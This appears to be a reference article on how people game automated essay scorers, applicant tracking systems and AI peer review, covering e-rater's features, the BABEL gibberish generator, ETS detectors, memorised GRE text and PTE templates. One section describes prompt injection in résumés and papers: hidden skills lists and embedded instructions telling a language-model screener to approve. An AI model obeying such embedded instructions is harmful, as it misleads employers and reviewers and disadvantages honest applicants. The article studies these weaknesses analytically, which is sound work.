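# Gaming of automated essay scoring, résumé screening and AI peer review

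## How machines score essays, résumés and papers, and what gaming them means

An automated assessor is software that scores, ranks or reviews a document to judge the person who submitted it. Examination boards use such software to mark essays, employers use it to sort job applications, and some scientists who referee papers for journals and conferences use a chatbot for part of the reading. People who know or suspect that a machine will assess them sometimes tailor their writing to it. When this raises their score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, it is usually called gaming.

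### Constructs and proxies

Gaming is possible because a computer measures a substitute for the quality a human judge cares about. In 1966, Ellis Page, who worked on computer grading at the University of Connecticut, called that quality a "trin", from "intrinsic", and the substitute a "prox", from "approximation". One of Page's examples was diction. No computer of the time could tell whether a word suited its sentence, but a program could calculate what share of an essay's words were missing from a list of common ones. Pupils with good diction probably use more uncommon words, so that share might work as a substitute. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes the passage and replaces Page's terms with the standard testing terms "construct" and "proxy". A construct is the quality an assessment is meant to measure, such as writing ability or fitness for a job, and a proxy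 is a measurable feature that stands in for it.

Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes a procedure that many later essay scorers followed in outline. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerical workers typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of each one, including commas, paragraphs, prepositions, spelling errors and average word length. Multiple regression then found the weights for these features that brought the weighted totals as close as possible to the teachers' marks. The totals correlated with the marks at 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best single predictor was how much word length varied within the essay (0.53), just ahead of average word length (0.51). Spelling errors correlated at only −0.21.

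Page then had the computer mark 138 essays with weights fitted on a different 138, and printed its correlations with four human judges in a table titled "Which one is the computer?" The correlations between any two of the five judges were between 0.44 and 0.61, and the computer's did not stand out. It reached this level of agreement even though most of its 30 measurements would stay the same if the words in every sentence were scrambled.

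That result shows less than it seems to, because the pupils were presumably writing for a teacher and had no reason to pad their vocabulary for a computer. Perelman, a longtime critic of machine scoring, compares a proxy to a wall of books in someone's house. The owner is probably well read, but interior decorators also buy books by the foot. Attali and Burstein make a related point in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006). They worked at ETS, the American testing organisation behind the GRE (for graduate school) and the TOEFL (for English learners), and e-rater is its essay scorer. They write that a program that measured only an essay's length could agree with human markers almost as well as human markers agree with one another, but would clearly not be valid. So a scorer can have a high agreement rate on good-faith documents, meaning ones whose writers made no attempt to game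 the assessor, even if anyone could fool it by typing more.

The link between proxy and construct can also weaken when nobody is trying to exploit it. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) describes an ETS comparison of human-written and AI-generated GRE essays, in which e-rater scored the AI-generated essays higher than trained human raters did. ETS had fitted e-rater to human writing, where clean grammar and good organisation usually accompany decent reasoning. Text from a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can be polished without being well reasoned. Hao does not count this as a flaw in e-rater, since the assumption held when ETS built it, though that distinction may not matter much to a university relying on the score.

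### Three kinds of assessor

A feature-based scorer is the direct descendant of Page's program. An essay goes in as plain text. The software measures a fixed list of features, converts each measurement into a standard form, weights and adds them, and stretches the result onto the marking scale:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ)

Here each z is how many standard deviations the essay is above or below average on one feature, each w is that feature's weight, and a and b fit the total to a scale such as 1 to 6. The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein describe has ten features, including error rates and average word length. Developers usually get the weights by fitting them to essays that people have already marked, though experts can also set them by hand. Anything that is not a feature, such as whether the essay's claims are true, does not count toward the score. The software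 may also put out an advisory, which marks an essay as unsuitable for machine scoring (because it is off topic or very repetitive, for example) and can send it to a person.

Keyword matchers are used in hiring. An applicant tracking system (ATS) is software that stores, searches and often ranks job applications. It first parses the résumé, splitting it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. It then compares these with terms from the job advert or a recruiter's search, and produces a match score, a ranked list or a set of search results. The presence of a word is a proxy for skill or experience, so in the crudest version an applicant who "kept the accounts" for ten years gets no credit for "bookkeeping". According to *Key findings* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, some employers also start with yes/no "kill questions",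 such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country, and filter out anyone who gives the wrong answer.

A language model receives the whole document together with written instructions, which might include a marking guide or a job description. It responds with text, which can be a score, a ranking, a summary or an entire referee's report with reasons. Word order and meaning affect the result, so an essay of long words in no sensible order should be less likely to score well, and "kept the accounts" should count as bookkeeping. But the model relies on patterns it learned in training, and there is no written list of the features that affect the score, so nobody can look up which of them are poor proxies. The model also follows instructions, which neither a regression formula nor a word search can do.

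In practice these types mix. An ATS may match keywords and also call on a language model, and an applicant generally can't tell which.

### The page and the text

Most résumés and papers arrive as PDF files. A PDF is largely a list of drawing instructions that specify each character's position, size and colour. Viewing software follows these instructions to render the page a person sees. Extraction software collects only the characters, and most automated assessors work from this extracted text. The rendered page and the extracted text usually match well enough, but they differ when a file contains hidden text, which a program extracts but a human reader does not see. The standard example is white letters on a white page. Some hidden text is an accident of formatting.

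Feature-based scorers and keyword matchers only count or search the text extracted from a document. A language model can also follow instructions in that text, because of how its input is put together. An employer's software joins the résumé's text to an instruction, such as to rate the candidate against a job description, and gives the model both as one stream. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to treat what follows as material rather than orders. The model then tends to do so, but this isn't guaranteed, because the same machinery processes the applicant's sentences and the employer's.

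Prompt injection takes advantage of this by placing text in material given to a language model to change what the model does with it. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés and distinguish two forms. Data injection adds hidden content with no command in it, such as a list of skills. Instruction injection adds text, hidden or visible, that tells the model how to judge the document. Over 90% of the injections they found were pure data. Calling a hidden skills list "prompt injection" stretches the term a little, since the list, unlike an instruction, would also work on a keyword matcher that has no prompt.

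### Which acts count as gaming

A score can rise for several reasons, and the definition of gaming must exclude some of them. The clearest exclusion is real improvement. A student who learns to build an argument writes better essays, so the score rises along with the ability it is meant to measure.

Honest presentation is harder to classify. An applicant moves the most relevant job to the top of the résumé because recruiters skim. A scientist states the main result in the abstract because referees look for it there. Neither becomes more able by doing so, and the definition, read literally, would count both as gaming. I think no such case is gaming, because the writer openly gives the reader true information that bears on the construct, so the score becomes more accurate as it rises.

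Lying fails that test, but it differs from gaming, which exploits the difference between what the assessor measures and what its owner wants to know. An invented degree would deceive a careful human reader too, and the remedy is to call the university rather than build a better automated reader. Similarly, a false "yes" to a kill question misstates a fact and exploits hardly any proxy. A single document can contain both lying and gaming.

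A student who prepares for an exam by learning what rare words mean and when to use them has improved their vocabulary, which is part of what most writing tests are meant to measure. Another student may memorise twenty impressive words from the same list and insert them wherever they can. This raises the count of uncommon words, a proxy for vocabulary, without improving the vocabulary itself, and the count can't distinguish the two students. Perelman complains that test preparation produces better test takers who are not necessarily better writers.

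It is honest for applicants to use a job advert's terms for skills they really have. A bookkeeper who changes "kept the accounts" to "bookkeeping" keeps software that matches exact words from missing a real skill, and a human recruiter who saw the edit would have no reason to object. This doesn't justify using the word fifteen times.

Hiding those same terms in white text is the hardest case to classify. It seems to count as gaming even if every hidden word is true, though it is milder than hiding skills one lacks. True terms may bring the score closer to what the applicant deserves, which resembles presentation. But the applicant could have put true and relevant terms on the visible page. Hiding them mostly helps when a person would discount them on sight, because there are too many or because nothing in the work history supports them. It also prevents a recruiter who checks the ranking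 against the page from seeing what produced it. Zhang and colleagues class hiding true terms and hiding false ones as data injection.

An instruction telling the model to approve doesn't need to be weighed in this way, because it contains no information, true or false, about the applicant or the paper. It would work as well for the worst candidate as for the best.

### How much judging machines now do

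AI use is hardest to count in peer review, because a reviewer can paste a manuscript into a chatbot without telling anyone. Zhang and colleagues mention that in 2025 some authors thought this likely enough to plant prompts in their papers. Their expectation isn't evidence of how many reviewers do it.

*The State of AI in HR in 2026* (House, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,900 human-resources professionals by SHRM, their American professional body, in which 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening among the common uses, so the share that screen résumés with AI should be no higher than 27%. Adoption of AI was far higher, at 60%, among organisations with 5,000 or more employees. Eurostat's 2025 figures, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, give a rough ceiling for Europe, where 11.8% of businesses with ten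 or more staff used AI to analyse written language of any sort. Both sources count organisations rather than applicants, and large employers receive a great many applications, so an applicant's chance of meeting such software is probably higher than these percentages suggest. The figures may also leave out plain keyword matching, which may not be counted as AI.

It is less clear whether a person looks at the result. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 UK employers, gathered between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, even though some of them believed their tools only supported a human decision. Employers tended to use the tools to score and rank CVs before any direct human contact. The ICO saw the most tension between efficiency and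 human involvement at the point of rejection. Because the evidence comes from conversations with employers who volunteered, not from an audit, it can't show how common this is across the economy.

School examinations are the most heavily automated of the three, at least in some American states. A machine alone scored about 90% of student essays on New Jersey's state tests in 2025, according to a state spokesperson in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. For the new tests of 2026, the contractor expected to send about 25% of responses to people. In Texas, an automated engine scores written responses first and at least 25% then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* describes the same arrangement in September 2026. Essays written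 in good faith can fare badly under this system. Dallas asked for human rescoring of 4,600 tests in 2024, and about 44% came back with higher marks, Government Technology reports. That figure is not the engine's error rate, because the district chose which tests to send and paid $50 for each one that did not improve.

ETS uses automated scoring differently in the TOEFL and the GRE. In the TOEFL version introduced on 21 January 2026, ETS's AI engine scores the writing and speaking sections, and human ratings are used to train and oversee the engine, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2025). GRE essays also get an e-rater score, but ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* states that experienced content experts review every response.

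## Nonsense essays that e-rater scored highly

ETS has published much of how e-rater works. Attali and Burstein described all ten features of the 2006 version, while the makers of a rival, IntelliMetric, used hundreds of features and kept them secret. This openness made e-rater's scores easier to explain and defend. It also made e-rater easier for critics to attack, and in 2014 Perelman and three students used the published description to design a program that writes high-scoring gibberish.

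### What e-rater measures

Four of the ten features are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling and missing punctuation) and style. The program finds grammatical errors by looking for pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech that are much rarer in edited English than expected. It then divides the number of errors by the number of words, so a long essay doesn't lose marks just for having more room for mistakes.

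Attali and Burstein add one to every error count before dividing it by the essay's word count, which makes essays with no errors easier to handle statistically. A flawless 1,000-word essay therefore has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, lower than the 1 in 200 for a flawless 200-word essay.

The program measures organisation and development by labelling stretches of an essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion, using patterns learned from essays annotated by hand. The organisation feature compares these parts with a standard five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three body paragraphs that each make and support a point, and a conclusion. Missing parts lower the value. Development is the average length of the parts.

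Attali and Burstein write that they took great care to keep their features fairly independent of essay length. I doubt that this worked for organisation and development. Perelman, who also draws on later ETS papers, describes organisation as a simple count of an essay's parts. Multiplying that count by development, the average length of the parts, gives roughly the length of the essay. These two features generally had the largest weights in the 2006 models.

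Two more features are vocabulary, which measures how rare the essay's words are in English generally, and word length, which is the average number of letters per word. By 2014 e-rater also measured sentence variety and the correct use of prepositions and collocations (words that usually go together, such as "heavy rain"), according to *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018).

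The last two of the original ten features come closest to measuring content. They compare an essay's words with those in essays on the same topic that human markers had given each score from 1 to 6. On average these features had only 15% of the total weight, and ETS left them out of the model it chose for the GRE. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research summaries, shows that this lowered e-rater's correlation with a human marker only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79 on the task that asks for an opinion on an issue and from 0.79 to 0.76 on the task that asks for a critique of an argument. A model without topic vocabulary also works for any question, so ETS didn't have to build a new one each time.

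That was a sensible choice for essays written in good faith. Nearly all honest candidates write about the topic, so checking for it adds little to the prediction of their marks. The check would add more if some candidates submitted nonsense.

E-rater combines the features into a score using the weighted sum described earlier. The weights usually come from linear regression on essays that people have marked. In the 2006 version, ETS then rescaled the results to match the average and spread of a single human marker's scores. Attali and Burstein found that scores from one fixed set of weights agreed with human markers about as well as scores from weights fitted to each test, so agreement on honest essays can't show which weights would be hardest to exploit.

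### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose one candidate writes 200 clear words that argue a single point well, and another writes 900 words of meaningless sentences in tidy paragraphs, full of long, rare words. The weights and values below are invented. Each value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average essay, and a positive value for errors means fewer errors than average.

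| Feature | Invented weight | Short good essay | Long nonsense essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.25 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Organisation | 0.30 | −0.9 | +1.0 |
| Development | 0.20 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Word rarity | 0.15 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Word length | 0.10 | 0 | +2.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **−0.21** | **+1.18** |

If the score is 3.5 plus twice the weighted total, the good essay gets 3.08 and the nonsense essay gets 5.86, which round to 3 and 6.

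The nonsense essay would outscore the good one even without its rare words. With average values for word rarity and word length, its total would be 0.605 and its score 4.71, which rounds to 5. The good essay loses marks on organisation and development because it is short, and it can't regain them by being right because the table has no row for accuracy.

Mark Shermis, a strong supporter of automated scoring, ran the Gettysburg Address through several early essay-scoring programs. Perelman reports that the 271-word speech earned only 2s and 3s. Lincoln wasn't answering an exam question, so this wasn't an entirely fair test of the programs.

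### ETS invites people to trick e-rater

Long before BABEL, ETS tested whether people could trick e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing experts and others to write GRE essays that the software would score incorrectly. They tested an older version than the one Attali and Burstein describe, and it used more than 60 features.

According to Wendler and Bridgeman's summary of the study, 27 people took part, including undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing-assessment specialists. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. They asked each participant to answer two exam questions, writing one essay per question that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why they expected e-rater to get the scores wrong.

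The participants submitted 63 essays. Two trained readers marked each one using the normal GRE criteria. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was trying to do. The researchers compared e-rater's score with the average of the two human marks.

Writers predicted that e-rater would score 30 of the essays too high, and it did so for 26 (87%). They predicted that it would score 24 too low, and it did so for 10 (42%). They made no prediction for the other nine. The errors were also larger among the 26 essays scored too high. Twenty of these were at least one point too high on a six-point scale, and three were at least three points too high. Of the 10 scored too low, four were half a point too low and none was more than two points too low.

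E-rater agreed with human readers more often when writers weren't trying to trick it. In a companion study by the same researchers, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote ordinary essays on the same kinds of task, and e-rater was within one point of a human reader 93% of the time. On the trick essays, it was within one point about 65% of the time. Agreement between human readers fell much less, from 99% to 92%.

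The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat one paragraph with a slightly different first sentence, a few substituted words and the remaining sentences in a new order. Other writers rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that some essays that e-rater gave a 6 only agreed with the passage they were supposed to analyse. The essays that e-rater scored too low had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

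Inflating scores was probably easier than deflating them because a writer can add the features e-rater counts to a bad essay by pasting in another paragraph or a few long words, without having anything to say. To deflate a score, the writer has to produce an essay that human readers admire but that lacks those features. This is hard because ETS chose them for being common in good essays, and a writer who abandons grammar and structure will lose the human readers' approval too. Subtle transitions are one of the few options, since a person can follow a connection without a "however" or "therefore". The study didn't test this explanation, but the tricks that worked are consistent with it.

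Some of the 26 inflated scores may not have resulted from tricks. E-rater then gave fewer very high and very low scores than human readers did, so it could easily score a terrible essay half a point too high. But this tendency can't account for gaps of three points. It also doesn't explain the imbalance, because it should have lowered the best essays' scores too.

ETS responded with advisories that flag repetition and essays that ignore the question. It tested a set of them on data from more than 750,000 GRE essays written in 2006 and 2007. Together they caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human markers had scored 0, a score used for off-topic responses, among others. When Attali and Burstein reviewed the research in 2006, they found only one published study, by Powers and colleagues, that directly tested essays written in bad faith. They wrote that more were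 surely needed.

### The BABEL generator

Perelman developed BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language) with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. They met once a week and had a working program after four weeks, which Perelman takes as a sign that the scoring engines were less sophisticated than the team had expected.

A user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL produces an essay of about 500 words. Nobody has published its exact workings, but Cahill and colleagues write that it builds on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a grammar, meaning a set of rules for assembling sentences with slots that the program fills from lists of words. The rules are easy to spot in the two sample essays that Perelman prints. One has a sentence that begins "Society will always authenticate curriculum", and the other has one that begins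 "Humankind will always encompass money". Both essays then place their subject in one academic field and then in a second.

This method suits e-rater's features well. The parts of speech mostly come in a normal order, so the program finds few odd pairs to count as grammatical errors. The paragraphs have transition phrases, and the word lists supply plenty of long, rare words. But the words have no connection to each other, as in "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

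BABEL makes grammatical mistakes. The essays that scored 6 contain "a affirmation" and the invented word "enlightenmented". Perelman cites research in which Criterion, the classroom product that uses e-rater, caught only about 40% of article errors and about 25% of preposition errors. An essay can apparently contain quite a few such mistakes with little effect on its score.

The team tried BABEL on four engines and reports high scores from all of them:

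- e-rater
- LightSide
- My Access, a classroom version of IntelliMetric
- EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX

These were the engines they could access. Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor is missing because Peter Foltz, a Pearson vice-president, turned Perelman down in 2012, saying Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's *ScoreItNow!™ Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE® General Test*, which gives users an immediate e-rater score. It accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, so Perelman made longer ones by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. This should have made a human reader even more suspicious, but it wouldn't lower a score based on the number and length of an essay's parts.

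Perelman submitted 19 pairs of essays, each with one issue essay and one argument essay. None of the 38 essays scored below 4, and 16 received the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. This is consistent with length having a large effect on scores, but estimating that effect properly would also require the lengths of the 22 essays that scored 4 or 5.

The experiment tested e-rater by itself, so it can't show what score the same essay would get in the real GRE, where a person would also read it.

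### ETS builds a BABEL detector

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They took 100 real ETS exam questions, 20 for each of five writing tasks, and had BABEL write at least 1,000 essays on each question. They put the total at 106,239, although their figures for the separate tasks add up to 109,211. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5, and none triggered an advisory, which confirmed Perelman's basic finding.

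A 2016 version added features for grammaticality, coherence and how well an essay uses its source material. Its scores for BABEL essays were somewhat lower, but still much higher than the essays deserved, as Cahill and colleagues acknowledge. The improvement was very uneven. The table gives Perelman's reading of Cahill and colleagues' score charts for the 2016 version, along with the Cahill team's counts of how many real essays the new BABEL advisory flagged.

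| Task | BABEL essays, 2016 version | Real essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate school test, issue essay | Mostly 4, the rest 3 | 1 of 70,874 |
| Graduate school test, argument essay | Mostly 3, the rest 4 | 1 of 71,023 |
| Teacher training test, opinion essay | About three-quarters 5 | 0 of 10,749 |
| English proficiency test, opinion essay | Mainly 4 | 12 of 142,888 |
| English proficiency test, comparison of two sources | Almost all 5 | 76 of 139,122 |

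Perelman believes that the English proficiency test was the TOEFL, and treats a 5 on it as a high mark out of 6. But the TOEFL's older writing tasks used a scale of 0 to 5, according to Examenexam's *Faq. Exámenes Toefl*. If Perelman has the right test, almost all the nonsense comparisons may have earned full marks.

Cahill and colleagues compared BABEL's essays with student essays on the same questions, chosen so that e-rater's scores had a similar distribution in both groups. For each feature, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on all five tasks, 0.97 to 0.99 for word length, and 0.97 to 1.00 for grammaticality. It was only 0.21 to 0.37 for mechanics, because good students and BABEL both make few spelling and punctuation errors.

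Cahill and colleagues suggest that BABEL's essays can score as well as student essays, despite being so unlike them, because of how e-rater adds up its features. The formula uses each feature's value even if no real writer has ever produced one like it. Regression fits a straight line to essays by real students, among whom a somewhat rarer vocabulary tends to go with a somewhat better mark. BABEL's vocabulary is outside the range of those essays, but the line continues to rise beyond it. With the invented weights above, an essay five standard deviations above average in word rarity would gain 1.5 points from that feature alone. A human marker would probably become suspicious of vocabulary much less unusual than that.

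Summing the feature scores also lets an essay's strengths make up for its weaknesses. The grammaticality feature, which depends partly on how common an essay's word sequences are, presumably lowered BABEL's scores in the 2016 version. But it was one term among about a dozen, and the essays still got credit for their paragraphs, transitions and spelling.

To fix this, Cahill and colleagues trained a separate classifier, a random forest, on the same features and left the formula unchanged. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes/no tests to the feature values. These tests can flag vocabulary that is too rare to be real, whereas a positive weight in the formula can only raise the score for rarer words. The classifier made no errors on 41,260 test essays, of which 21,851 came from BABEL and 19,409 from students.

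The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because vocabulary had a statistic of 1.00 and a single cut-off on that feature would have separated nearly all the essays in each task. E-rater already measured what was needed to spot BABEL essays.

The classifier also had to avoid flagging honest students' essays, which was harder. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 real exam essays and report in their abstract that it flagged 76, but that number matches the comparison task alone. The total for all five tasks is 90, or about one essay in 5,000, so the discrepancy makes little practical difference. Human markers had given one of the flagged essays a 2 and had either scored the rest 1 or lower or judged them unscorable. ETS planned to build the advisory into e-rater and send flagged essays to a human marker, or give them a 0 where no marker was available, as on a practice site.

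### What the detector leaves unsolved

ETS and Perelman agree that nobody will use BABEL in an exam. Candidates work on locked-down computers, and Cahill and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce such text from memory. They therefore consider BABEL an extreme case, against which the GRE and TOEFL already had some protection. When e-rater's score was far from a human marker's, ETS sent the essay to more human markers and usually discarded the machine score.

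Perelman argues that since no student can use BABEL, a BABEL detector is "a solution in search of a problem". The generator demonstrated that e-rater rewards length and rare words even when they are meaningless. Students can learn to supply both, and an advisory trained to recognise BABEL's output will almost certainly miss their essays. He adds that e-rater favours the kind of prose that style guides have long told writers to avoid.

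Perelman has the better argument about what the advisory does. The 2016 version of e-rater still gave BABEL essays scores of 3 to 5, and the advisory only flags those scores for ETS to ignore. Cahill and colleagues don't really dispute this. They write that BABEL essays are probably easier to catch than essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text, and that e-rater needs better measures of meaning.

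They tried one such measure themselves. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists, and then averages the similarity of every pair of content words in the essay. An essay about snow will mention cold, winter and ice, which have similar lists. BABEL chooses words at random, so its words should be less similar, and they were on all five tasks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was at least 0.90 on four of the tasks. On the comparison task, where almost all of BABEL's essays still scored 5, it was only 0.60, so a cut-off strict enough to catch most of them would also have flagged many honest essays.

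There is less evidence on whether ordinary students can exploit the same weakness. ETS's main evidence is a 2014 experiment by Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni. They had a program randomly choose up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays and replace them with longer, rarer synonyms, to imitate a candidate who memorises a personal list of substitutions. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction scored higher.

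Perelman objects to the 5% limit, which allows only 10 substitutions in a 200-word essay. A determined candidate could manage more. The experiment also left the length and structure of the essays largely unchanged, although organisation and development had the most weight in the models Attali and Burstein describe. In the worked example, word rarity and word length have a combined weight of 0.25, so an essay would have to rise by two standard deviations on both to gain one point, which ten new words are unlikely to achieve.

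The two experiments are compatible because Bejar and colleagues applied one trick lightly to sensible essays, while BABEL applied several tricks heavily to nonsense. A coached candidate falls somewhere in between, perhaps with a decent essay that is 200 words too long and contains thirty showy words. Neither experiment shows how many points that candidate would gain. This also weakens Perelman's conclusion that ETS should immediately stop using e-rater to score the TOEFL and the teachers' test. The BABEL results make a strong case against letting e-rater score such tests alone, but they don't show that many real scores are wrong.

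The advisory may sometimes catch more than BABEL essays, judging by one of the flagged student essays. It summarises a text about flatworms and is full of typing errors, but it also refers to "the perusing entry" instead of "the reading passage", as if someone, or some software, had replaced ordinary words with fancier ones. This is only one essay, and it was written so poorly that it would hardly have fooled a human marker.

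### How the GRE and TOEFL use e-rater now

How much a high e-rater score helps a candidate depends on how ETS combines it with human marks, which has changed. In 2014 the GRE used what ETS called a check score. One person marked the essay, and if e-rater's rounded score was different, a second person marked it too. The reported score came only from the human marks. ETS chose this system because e-rater gave candidates from mainland China much higher scores than human markers did. ETS researchers thought memorised passages might be the reason.

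By 2020, according to the ETS web pages that Perelman quotes, the GRE was averaging the human marker's score with e-rater's if the two closely agreed, and otherwise a second person marked the essay. This system and a check score would both send a BABEL essay to a second person, since a human 1 and a machine 6 are far apart. Milder gaming could lead to different results. If a human marker gives a 4 and padding lifts e-rater's score to 5, averaging could give the candidate 4.5, while a check score would send the essay to another person. Perelman also thought the averaging was unfair to candidates who believed ETS's statement that the score mainly reflected critical thinking, because half of the score came from software that can't detect critical thinking.

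The current rule is less clear, because ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) mentions e-rater's score without explaining how it affects the final mark. Content experts still review every response as well, so gibberish is unlikely to earn a high mark. Since September 2023, candidates have written one 30-minute essay instead of two, so a second essay can no longer reduce the effect of a scoring mistake.

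The TOEFL relies more on automated scoring. According to the website TOEFL Resources, both a person and the software scored every response under the old system. The site also quotes an ETS document saying that AI now "manages most of the scoring" while human raters review a sample. That wording is vague, as the site points out, but it fits ETS's description of the AI engine in the January 2026 version. If most responses have no human reader, ETS has to rely more on the advisories to catch nonsense.

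The new test, however, leaves less room for padding. Its writing section lasts about 23 minutes and consists of building sentences, writing an email and contributing to an academic discussion. It no longer includes the comparison of two sources, the task on which BABEL did best. ETS doesn't call the new engine e-rater or list its features, so outsiders can't tell whether long words and long paragraphs still raise scores as much as they did.

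## What students do to the graders they really face

The people who wrote trick essays for ETS in 2001 and the team behind BABEL wanted to expose a weakness. Candidates who want a better mark have no reason to publish their methods, so the evidence about them comes mostly from the testing companies' own records and from a few families who talked to reporters.

### Memorised passages in the GRE

The best-known sign of real gaming is a gap between machine and human scores on GRE essays from mainland China. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, a summary of work they had published in 2012, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) compared e-rater with human markers on about 3,000 issue essays and another 3,000 argument essays. The two averages were nearly the same for most countries, but on issue essays from mainland China, e-rater's average was 3.74 and the human average was 3.29.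 Perelman describes this gap as over half a point and gives the effect size as 0.60, but that figure is in standard deviations, and the gap is 0.45 of a point.

The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were getting candidates to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. A human marker would mark such text down for being somewhat off topic, while e-rater would detect only the tidy prose. They suspected this partly because Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland, had a much smaller gap, so language didn't seem to be the cause. Another reason was that the mainland gap was smaller on argument essays, where candidates have to criticise a particular piece of reasoning and a generic passage is harder to fit in.

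A follow-up study, Ramineni and Williamson's *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018), seems to weaken the second reason. Expert markers reread essays that e-rater and people had scored differently. According to passages quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, the markers found memorised "shell text" throughout the essays from China, particularly in the argument essays. If shell text were the main cause of the gap, we would expect the gap to be largest in the argument essays, but it was smallest there.

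An earlier report on the same research, in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, gives other explanations. It covers 4,005 issue essays that candidates in mainland China wrote in 2009 and 2010. The essays were longer than average and had more language errors, but also higher organisation scores and rarer words. The researchers concluded that e-rater overvalues length, penalises language errors too little and occasionally undervalues content. Human markers also seemed to apply conditional rules (something like "no high mark without original ideas"), whereas e-rater just adds everything up.

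Perelman points in particular to mistakes with "a" and "the". E-rater misses many of them, which may favour native speakers of Mandarin. But that should have raised e-rater's scores for Taiwanese essays too, and it doesn't appear to have done so. Human markers gave the Taiwanese issue essays in that sample an average of 2.76, lower than the mainland's 2.96, and e-rater's average for the Taiwanese essays was almost identical at 2.73.

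Memorisation and overvalued length are compatible explanations, since a memorised frame supplies the length, structure and rare words that e-rater rewards. But a candidate who honestly learned a lot of vocabulary and wrote a lot would produce the same pattern. Group averages can also differ without gaming. E-rater gave African American candidates' argument essays slightly lower scores than human markers did (3.1 against 3.3), and ETS did not suggest that gaming was involved. The GRE data therefore make it likely that some candidates were reciting, but don't show how many, or how much of the 0.45 gap they account for.

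Not all of this recitation was clearly gaming. ETS trained its markers to treat shell text neutrally and look for ideas beyond it, and some markers thought certain candidates used it cleverly to organise original work. E-rater had no such training, but at the time it served only as a check on human marks, so the inflated scores did not reach candidates' results. ETS also built software that looks for passages closely resembling another candidate's essay.

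### Templates in the Pearson Test of English

Firmer evidence comes from a rival exam, the Pearson Test of English, which people take for university places, jobs and residency, and which uses automated scoring. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) report that some candidates submit essays made from a template, which is a whole essay with gaps for the topic. One template that the team found online begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge" and continues in that style to a conclusion about benefits "too great to ignore". Because one template fits many questions, candidates don't have to memorise a different essay for each.

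Human markers were unreliable at spotting templates. They tended to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt when they first saw one, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. When two markers independently judged whether 4,000 answers were templated, they agreed on 77%. Templates are harder to spot than BABEL's prose, which anyone can recognise after reading a paragraph, because a good template looks like a slightly pompous essay until it is compared with many others.

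Pearson's detector matches stretches of an answer against the question and a list of known templates, counts the remaining words that the candidate seems to have written, and classifies the answer from those counts. On 106 test answers, it caught 32 of the 55 that people had labelled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the others. Pearson set it to be cautious because a false accusation could keep someone from getting a visa.

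After the first release, the detection rate fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up templates, and when they looked at recent answers and social media, they found that candidates had switched to new ones. Influencers were telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed". Detections jumped after each later release, then fell again as influencers updated their advice.

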